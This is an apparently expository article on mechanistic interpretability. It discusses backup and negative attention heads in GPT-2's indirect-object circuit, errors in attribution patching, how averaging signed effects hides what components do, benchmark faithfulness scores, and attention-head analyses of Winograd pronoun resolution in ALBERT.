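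Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. This supports their account of self-repair, but the other three heads didn't fit it. The linear relationship holds only for λ between −1 and 1, and the main experiments cover one task at one position in the text. The smooth response in that range makes a sudden switch unlikely for the components that fit, but doesn't rule one out elsewhere.

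### Three patterns of interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues sort the IOI heads by their denoising effect and their interaction, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. They find three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup compensation | Name Mover 9.9 | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| Context-specific | Induction head 5.5 | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
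| Harmful | Negative Name Mover 10.7 | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Restoring its output in the corrupted run pushes the model strongly towards "Mary". Replacing its output in the clean run has an effect of only 0.294, the twelfth largest noising effect, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Copy suppression probably contributes to the gap. In the clean run, the Negative Name Movers cancel part of what 9.9 writes, so removing 9.9 also removes some of their opposition. The corrupted text doesn't contain "Mary", so these heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to.

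The context-specific heads show the reverse. Head 5.5 helps detect that "John" occurs twice, which is useful only if the later heads can use that information. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring 5.5 there has almost no effect. The other Induction heads, the Duplicate Token heads and the Previous Token heads behave similarly. S-Inhibition head 8.6 is the most extreme case, with the largest noising effect of any head (+1.214) and a denoising effect of −0.021.

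In the harmful pattern, a head opposes the correct name in both directions, but less so in the clean run. Only the two Negative Name Movers clearly fit this pattern. "Harmful" describes their effect on this task, but the same heads reduce the model's loss on ordinary text.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that quite different relationships can produce interactions of the same sign, so a positive interaction does not necessarily mark an input of an AND gate, or a negative one an input of an OR gate. To show this, they measured how each head's noising effect changes when they also remove one particular other head. If two heads are inputs of an AND gate, removing one should make the other less useful.

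The context-specific heads behaved this way, with a negative change in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head. The change was positive in all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover, because removing the S-Inhibition head made the Negative Name Mover less harmful. These pairs should also have shown a negative change, since the Negative Name Movers too have positive interactions with the rest of the model.

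Treating 10.7 as an input of an AND gate that lowers the logit of "Mary", and reversing all the signs accordingly, does not fix the problem. With the signs reversed, the pairing with head 8.6 looks like an AND gate, since removing 8.6 halves the effect of 10.7. But the interaction of 10.7 with the whole model becomes −0.365, which is the sign of an OR gate. A gate can describe how two particular heads work together, but a head may interact differently with different components.

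The backup heads don't fit a single gate either. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have negative interactions with the whole model, as inputs of an OR gate should. But removing the Name Movers changes their effects by at most 0.02, whereas the effects of substitutes would grow. Head 10.2 has a much weaker interaction (−0.07), yet its effect rises from +0.05 to +0.31 when the Name Movers are removed. A researcher has to remove heads together to find out which ones replace which.

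### Small and negative effects don't show irrelevance

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with everyday causes. Mueller uses a standard example of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if just one of them had held back. Testing one cause at a time therefore suggests that neither rock mattered.

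If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's hits nothing. Billy's rock is then a spare cause, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller regards backup heads as an example. A researcher can find a spare cause by first removing the main one. Overdetermination is harder to detect because neither cause stands out at first.

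Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often push towards the same answer, but their contributions usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. Even partial overlap is a practical problem, though, because researchers often discard components whose effects fall below some threshold, and redundancy can reduce an important component's effect below it.

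Gong and colleagues prove that measuring the intact model more carefully can't always solve the problem. They construct a case in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activation, tiny changes to either affect the output equally, and removing either one alone has no effect. The two differ only after the main components are removed.

Mueller recommends inserting activations where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. This works for some of the IOI backup heads. The four that resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising (insertion) effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising (removal) effect. Denoising is less effective for the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, which rank between 19th and 139th by denoising effect but are all in the top 26 by noising effect.

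Testing every combination would avoid these blind spots, but 26 heads already form about 67 million subsets. When the main components are known, Gong and colleagues propose removing them and ranking every other head by how much its effect on the output grows. On IOI, this ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

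The shortcut measures the size of effects, not their sign, so it doesn't show whether a head has begun to help or hurt. Its results outside IOI are more modest. In eight other models, it improved a circuit more than adding random heads did, but it did better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

A negative effect, like a small one, is not a good reason to discard a component. Head 11.2 has an effect of −0.36, but it contributes more to the repair than any other backup. Researchers who keep only supporting components when they assemble a circuit would miss it.

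### How far the IOI results generalise

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that IOI is an unusually favourable case because its circuit has distinct groups of heads, and the interactions are fairly consistent within most groups. If a model spread a task across many components with overlapping functions, each interaction would mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could also check their patterns against the work of Wang and colleagues, who had already removed whole groups of heads. Most tasks have no such reference, and measuring interactions doesn't replace the search over combinations.

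The patterns also depend on the corrupted prompt. When it swaps the two names instead of replacing them with unrelated ones, the interactions almost disappear and all four Induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising effect. These include head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed early MLPs from GPT-2 small in another task, Greater-Than, where the model completes a year with a later one. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the metric by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This is some evidence that each MLP partly compensates for the other, as backup heads do, but nobody had previously removed these MLPs in pairs, so there are no independent results to compare with.

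Names such as "Backup Name Mover" can mislead, because they describe what a head does under certain interventions on certain prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that seem to have a role still perform it when their activations are moved into another prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head mattered for adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring its activation repaired 82% of the damage from an ablation. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control activation from a prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.338, so the head carried general context rather than the instruction to add.

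## Averaging signed scores over prompts and choosing a circuit

Wang and colleagues assembled the IOI circuit by studying groups of heads one after another. Automatic methods instead score every unit on many prompts, average each unit's scores, rank the averages and keep the top-ranked units. These units are usually edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Estimating the scores can give an effect the wrong sign, and averaging or ranking them can remove the sign.

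### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and prompt pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids most of the runs by estimating effects from gradients. The gradient ∇Y at a component gives the rate at which the metric Y changes as each number in the component's activation changes. With δ for the replacement activation minus the original one,

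change in Y ≈ δ · ∇Y

Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all components. In noising, replacing a supporting component lowers the metric, so the signed effect is this change with its sign reversed. For an edge, δ comes from the sending component and ∇Y from the receiving component's input.

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens and the first has a match score 5 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.993. A patch that removes the 5-point lead lowers the weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. But the curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

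They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is +0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 20% gives a total of −0.08, so the component appears to be opposing. To address this, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This recovers components that the ordinary estimate misses, but the result no longer has a sign.

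Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

change in Y = δ · ∇Y + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the component's activation. Suppose the first term is +0.2, the second is −0.5 and the remainder is negligible. The gradient estimate is then a 0.2 increase in the metric, but the patch actually lowers it by 0.3. In noising, attribution patching would therefore label a supporting component as opposing.

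A second backward pass gives Hδ without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, here 2.5. A score far below 1 means the gradient estimate is probably sound. At around 1 or above, the estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. The curvature must account for how all later layers respond. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

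The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

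In Pythia-410M, the patch moves the activations so far that a single correction overshoots. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps, each with its own gradient and curvature, removes most of the overshoot. Estimates for factual recall remain poor even with five steps.

The correction can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit, has the 7th largest true effect in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, while the corrected estimate ranks it 12th. A researcher could have seen from its reliability score of 1.32 that it needed checking. Zhang and Wang rank heads by the size of their effects, so we can't tell from these results how often the correction fixes a wrong sign.

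A popular alternative, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Most of the circuit scores below come from this method.

### What an average over prompts hides

Even if every score is exact, the average can hide what a component does. Here are invented signed effects for five components on four prompts:

| Component | Effects on the four prompts | Mean signed effect | Mean absolute effect | Share positive |
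|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| B | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| C | +2.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| D | +2.0, −2.0, +2.0, −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| E | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% |

A and C look the same by mean signed effect, although C opposes the correct answer on three of the four prompts. D looks as irrelevant as E by this measure, although D has large effects on every prompt. The mean absolute effect shows that D has large effects, but doesn't distinguish A from B. The share of positive prompts distinguishes A, B and C from one another, but not D from E. The two means together distinguish all five components, but only the share of positive prompts shows that C opposes the correct answer more often than it supports it.

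Head 10.7 is a milder case of C because its average benefit on ordinary text comes mainly from the size of its helpful effects rather than how many it has.

Kramár and colleagues measure how much the signs cancel:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects

The ratio is 0 for A and B, 0.375 for C, and 1 for D and E. They calculated it for IOI in models of several sizes and report that cancellation is frequent, so they take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. This discards the sign and also prevents errors from cancelling. If a component has no effect but its estimated scores alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, its mean absolute score stays at 0.1 however many prompts the researcher adds.

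Cancellation is more likely when the prompts have different forms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found circuits separately for 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The models also used different circuits for different templates of IOI and Greater-Than. An average over all templates can therefore describe a mixture of circuits that the model never uses on any single prompt. According to the paper, a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

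Researchers who study Winograd sentences face this problem as well as the cancellation between the two directions of a swap. The sentences differ in wording and length, and the same head could support the correct referent in one construction and oppose it in another.

### Averaging over token positions

Most automatic methods also add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so scores of opposite sign can cancel. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an edge that scores 100 at one token, the highest score of any edge, but ranks last because negative scores at other tokens cancel it.

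Summing the edge's effects across tokens can be reasonable, because the effects may cancel when a researcher patches the edge at every token at once. But a circuit built from the sum has to include the edge at every token or at none, even if the edge matters at only one.

Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. For one ranking, they took absolute values at every token before adding them up. For the other, they added the signed scores within each prompt first, so opposite signs could cancel. When they compared the top 1% of edges in each ranking, 17.1% of the edges in one list were missing from the other. Lists made by the same method from different sets of prompts differed by only 3.9%, so sampling variation can't explain the gap. For the top 10% of edges, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

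Taking absolute values before summing causes a different error, because an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by the sum of absolute values and by the largest absolute value in each prompt, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%.

They score every edge separately at each token, including the connections through which attention moves information between tokens. This is simple if all prompts have the same length. If the lengths differ, they divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than conventional ones and matched the model about as well.

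Using spans doesn't entirely remove the problem, because Haklay and colleagues still add signed scores over the tokens within a span and then average them over prompts. If an edge helps at "Black" and harms at "Plague", its scores can still cancel out.

### Signs that change between samples

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, calculated each edge's average EAP-IG score on each of 10 samples of data from the same task. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had an average that was positive in some samples and negative in others, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They left out only edges whose mean score was within 0.000001 of zero, so many of the edges that changed sign may have negligible effects.

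The other edges don't necessarily have consistent effects from prompt to prompt. Component C in the table above would probably have a positive average in every large sample, even though it opposes the correct answer on most prompts. The test shows whether the researcher has enough data to determine the sign of the average.

Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping to filter out unstable edges. From a dataset of N prompts, they draw N prompts at random, allowing repeats, and score every edge on this new set. They do this τ times, usually 10. For each edge they then compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the τ scores, and the interval

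μ ± 1.96 σ / √τ

They keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the same side as μ.

This filter is more lenient than a usual 95% interval because it divides σ by √τ. The spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty of an average over N prompts, so the usual interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing by √τ makes the interval narrower as the number of resamples grows, even with no new data. Suppose μ is 0.10, σ is 0.12 and the threshold is zero. With τ = 10, the filter's interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the edge passes. The usual interval would run from −0.14 to 0.34, and about two of the ten resamples would give this edge a negative score.

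Changing the scoring method can also make the selection more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradients at each step between the two inputs, even if the activation barely changes during some steps. The paper instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as they did with EAP-IG.

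### Scoring size and direction separately

An estimate can be good at identifying which components matter but poor at identifying the sign of their effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested these separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They examined 116 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews.

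First they trained a classifier to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and used several methods to estimate each feature's contribution to its prediction. Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". One correlation compared the sizes of the estimates and the effects, and another compared the signed values. The results for a linear classifier were:

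| Estimate | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score, averaged over sentences | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Classifier weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The averaged scores from SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, gave some indication of which features mattered but none of their direction. The classifier's weights gave some indication of direction but none of which features mattered. Only the correlations of 0.26 and 0.41 were statistically reliable.

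The definition of SHAP scores helps explain this. For a linear classifier, a feature's score in a sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation there and its average activation in a set of reference sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew the reference and test sentences at random from the same data, so these differences should average about zero, and the sign of the mean score is largely due to chance. The mean is then a poor guide to the direction of a feature's effect, even if every individual score is correct.

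Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of effects better than averaged scores did. When the classifier was a small neural network and only features active in the sentence were included, averaging raised the scores' correlation with the size of the effects from 0.08 to 0.37 but changed their correlation with the direction from 0.09 to −0.44.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. Its estimates also describe the classifier, while the measured effects are on GPT-2's own output, so we should expect some disagreement. To check the averages, Xie and Al-Moubayed record the share of sentences in which a feature's score has its most common sign. Patching studies could record the same share for each head.

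### Two scores for a circuit

After averaging the scores, researchers have to decide whether to rank a strongly opposing edge near the top or at the bottom. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that earlier studies mixed two goals. Some studies looked for components that improve performance on a task, while others looked for all components that affect performance in either direction, and both called their measure faithfulness.

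The benchmark tests a circuit by giving every edge outside it the activation from a counterfactual prompt. With m for the logit difference,

faithfulness f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

In the empty circuit, all edges carry counterfactual activations. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the full model's preference for the correct answer, and 1 means that it has exactly the same preference. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two scores. With k for the share of edges in the circuit,

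CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score to get a high CPR, putting opposing edges last, and by absolute score to get a low CMD.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit without opposing edges may have a larger logit difference in favor of the correct answer than the full model does. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 and four edges contribute +5, +3, +2 and −4, so the full model's difference is 6. The following table shows f as we add the edges to the circuit in three different orders.

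| Edges in the circuit | Signed order: +5, +3, +2, −4 | Absolute order: +5, −4, +3, +2 | Mixed order: +5, +3, −4, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average f | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The averages in the last two rows correspond roughly to CPR and CMD. The signed order has the highest average f, as intended. But the absolute order is the worst of the three at matching the model, because it adds the large opposing edge before most of the edges that this edge normally counteracts.

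Real circuits can overshoot the full model by much more. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 for GPT-2 small and 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B on IOI. Averaged over circuit sizes, the Gemma circuits therefore increase the correct name's advantage over the incorrect one by about three times as much as the full model does, relative to the empty circuit.

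Exact patching doesn't guarantee a better circuit than gradient estimates. On IOI, its CMD for GPT-2 small was 0.02, slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.03, but its CMD for Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because exact patching is slow. They also note that both methods score each edge on its own, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

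### How many opposing edges to keep

Nikankin and colleagues observed that ranking by absolute score can select too many opposing edges, as in the table above. They therefore set a minimum share of positive edges, called the positive-negative ratio. If the ratio is 0.6 and the circuit will have 1,000 edges, they first take the 600 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 400 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. In the four-edge example, requiring at least 60% positive edges produces the mixed order, which comes closest to the full model.

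They compared this rule and the bootstrap filter with the benchmark's standard selection on six combinations of model and task. ARC is a set of school science questions, and they used the easier ones.

| Model and task | CPR, standard | CPR, bootstrap filter | CMD, standard | CMD, bootstrap filter | CMD, positive-negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
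| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The bootstrap filter raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, increasing it more than tenfold for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. One likely reason is that the filter discards many edges whose effects are individually small or uncertain but add up. A circuit without those edges can still strongly favor the correct answer, but it can't reproduce the full model, however many of the remaining edges it includes.

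The positive-negative ratio improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three. The best ratio depended on the model. In a variant that used integer programming to choose all edges jointly, requiring at least 60% positive edges improved CMD for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. For Gemma-2 on IOI and multiple choice, lower minimums worked better.

These results come from the same validation data that Nikankin and colleagues used to choose the ratio. On the public test sets, the ratio combined with integer programming beat the standard selection in four of six cases, each time by less than 5%. Integer programming finds edges with a higher total score than the standard method does, but this hardly improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores themselves don't capture the edges' true importance.

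Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition for which Nikankin and colleagues developed these methods, suggest that removing inconsistent edges may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. The results for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions are a counterexample, because the combined method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG (1.22 against 1.05) but a much worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

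### Performing the task or describing the model

Mueller and colleagues regard the two goals as equally valid. A researcher who wants to know which parts enable a model to solve a task has good reason to rank edges by signed score, because opposing edges take up space in a small circuit and make it worse at the task.

However, the result doesn't describe the model. Without the Negative Name Mover heads, Wang and colleagues' isolated IOI circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, compared with 3.55 for the whole of GPT-2 small, so it can't be used to explain why the full model's logit difference isn't larger.

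Opposing components matter most when the model is wrong. Haklay and colleagues studied sentences from WinoBias in which Llama-3-8B chooses the wrong profession for a pronoun because of a gender stereotype. Their metric is the logit of the correct profession minus that of the incorrect one, so the components that cause the biased answer have negative effects. Keeping only supporting components would therefore remove the mechanism they were looking for.

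Searches for a circuit can miss opposing heads for other reasons too. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) reports finding the Negative Name Movers, which earlier automatic methods had struggled to find. Its method compresses each head's output into a code and looks for codes that occur only in prompts with a valid answer. Because the method doesn't measure effects on the answer, it can reveal that a head is involved in a task, but not whether the head supports or opposes the answer.

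A circuit chosen by absolute score can match the model's logit difference without containing the right parts. For example, if it omits one edge that contributes +2 and another that contributes −2, its faithfulness is still 1. Measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes makes such coincidences less likely to dominate the score. Faithfulness is also unstable on individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces extremely poor values mainly to prompts on which the full model responds weakly to the changed input, which makes the denominator in the faithfulness formula small.

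Faithfulness measured with KL divergence can also favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts and used another to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. Across four methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute this partly to the replaced activations outside the circuit, which change the inputs to the components inside it. Restoring some of the original activations reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had selected.

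Agreement on answers is also an incomplete test. Like accuracy, it changes only when the preferred answer changes, so a circuit that omits the opposing heads could agree with the model on nearly every prompt and still be much too confident in its answers.

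## Which attention heads resolve pronouns in Winograd sentences

After reading "the fish ate the worm", people know that the worm is no longer alive and can guess that the fish was hungry, although the sentence states neither. Psychologists explain this with situation models, which are mental representations of the people, things and relations that a text implies, built up as a person reads. Yamakoshi and colleagues asked whether language models build something similar, and searched for the attention heads involved.

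A model that resolves "he" correctly in both sentences about Paul's phone call to George behaves as if it represented the situation. Yamakoshi and colleagues limit this claim to behaviour on the task and don't claim that models represent situations the way people do.

### 200 pairs in four versions

Hector Levesque proposed Winograd sentences as a test of common sense in 2011. The original collection, the Winograd Schema Challenge, has 273 problems, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026). WinoGrande, a 2019 collection, has about 44,000 sentences written by crowdworkers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Its creators used an algorithm to remove sentences that a program could solve from statistical patterns in the words' vectors.

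Yamakoshi and colleagues took pairs from both collections. The algorithm had often removed one sentence of a WinoGrande pair, leaving only 1,361 pairs intact. They kept pairs in which both nouns come before the pronoun, the context word (the one that changes) comes after it, and the verb shows whether the pronoun is singular or plural. After some manual editing they had 200 pairs, 162 from WinoGrande and 38 from the original challenge. The two sentences of a pair always have the same number of tokens, so every vector in one has a counterpart in the other.

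They wrote each pair in four versions:

| Condition | Example | What identifies the referent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available. | the adjective |
| Context and syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available. | the adjective and the verb |
| Syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't / wasn't ___. | the verb |
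| Synonym | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available. | the adjective, but the referent is George both times |

In the syntax condition, a second blank hides the adjective, so the model has to rely on grammar. The synonym condition has 400 pairs because each of the 400 original sentences is paired with its own version containing a near-synonym.

### Strict and weak accuracy

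The strict test requires the model to prefer the correct noun in both sentences of a pair, while the weak test only requires a shift in the right direction. A model that ignored the context word would score 0% on the strict test, and tossing a coin for each sentence would give 25%.

| Model | Context, strict | Context, weak | Syntax, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 11.0% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
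| BERT, large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa, large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| ALBERT, second largest | 18.5% | 59.5% | 90.0% |
| ALBERT, largest | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | | |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3% | | |
| People | 94.1% | | |

Among the models that predict masked words, only the largest ALBERT does better than chance on the strict test. The others do worse because they usually prefer the same noun in both sentences. The weak test is easier, but a model can pass it by luck. If a model shifts its preference at random on the pairs it can't handle, it should pass about as many of them as it fails. ALBERT fails 18.5% of pairs, so it would pass about as many by luck and use the context word on about 63%, compared with 19% for the base version of BERT.

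GPT-4's scores come from a different procedure, in which it answered an explicit question about each sentence 50 times. The human score probably counts the most common answer to each sentence, since individual answers were right only 87% of the time. GPT-4's individual answers were right 82% of the time when it reasoned step by step. The gap between GPT-4 and people is 5 points on individual answers and 27 points on the strict test.

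Yamakoshi and colleagues couldn't swap activations in GPT-4 because the public can only use it through an interface that hides them. They chose the largest ALBERT model because it scored best of the open models, which gave them the most correctly answered pairs to study. BERT's base version got only 22 pairs right. ALBERT also uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so each of its 64 heads can act up to 12 times, on different input in each layer.

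### Winograd tests since 2023

These scores are from 2023, and the models in the table are no longer current and had no special training for the task. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2019 several systems fine-tuned on such problems had passed 90% on the original challenge.

*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the 1,767 English sentences of the WinoGrande test set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning off 83.5%. WinoGrande's creators reported human accuracy of 94%. Ojastu and colleagues also found that 89 of the sentences were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so a perfect score would mean little.

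These figures score each sentence separately. If all the sentences came in pairs, an accuracy of 94.7% would guarantee a strict score of at least 89.4%, since each error can make only one pair wrong. That is far above GPT-4's 67.3%, though GPT-4 was tested on different sentences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 81.5% for the larger V4 model before the training that turns it into an assistant, which by the same reasoning guarantees a strict score of only 63%.

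A model can get many single sentences right and still fail on almost every pair. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses twin items with different answers to test whether models track which value currently holds in a conversation. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 43.4% of the items but got both twins right in only 2.7% of the pairs.

Other pronoun tests remain hard for smaller open models. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions trained on another model's reasoning. Accuracy on six pronoun datasets rose by a relative 31%, but after training most models scored just above random guessing where a random baseline applies.

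### From the context word to the mask

The layer analysis covers pairs that ALBERT gets strictly right in both the context and the syntax condition. The statistical tests have 57 degrees of freedom, which implies 58 pairs, or 29% of the dataset. At each layer, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped one token's vector at a time and grouped the results by position: the context word, the two candidate nouns, the mask, the verb, and the rest of the sentence.

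In the early layers, only swaps at the context word matter, and their effect starts to fade around layer 9. Meanwhile, effects appear elsewhere:

| Position | First layer with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Mask | 6 |
| Rest of the sentence | 7 |
| Candidate nouns | 9 |

In the phone-call sentence, the early effects outside the context word are at "tried to call" and the comma. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the comma may be a neutral place to collect information about a whole phrase. They found no systematic effects at full stops or at the markers that open and close the input.

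They describe information as flowing from the context word to the rest of the sentence, then to the nouns, and finally to the mask. The effect sizes support part of this account, since swapping at the nouns still has a larger effect than swapping at the mask in layer 11, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). But in the table, the first effect at the mask appears in an earlier layer than the first effects anywhere else. They also write that effects at the rest of the sentence came before those at the mask, which contradicts their layer numbers. Either the layer numbers 6 and 7 are reversed, or some information reaches the mask by a shorter route.

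In the syntax condition, the mask becomes the position where swapping has the largest effect much sooner, at about layer 7. Nearly all the activity in the example sentence is at the verb and the mask. The same happens when both cues are available, so ALBERT seems to use the grammatical cue when there is one, even if the adjective would give the same answer.

The largest RoBERTa model shows a similar pattern, but the smaller models don't. Information flows from the context word to the mask in all the models, though only the larger ones also show effects at the nouns and the rest of the sentence.

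In another experiment, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped the outputs of all attention heads in a given layer and every earlier one. The results largely matched those from swapping the whole vectors, which suggests that the information reaching the nouns, the mask and the other words comes mostly through attention.

### A proposed route through five heads

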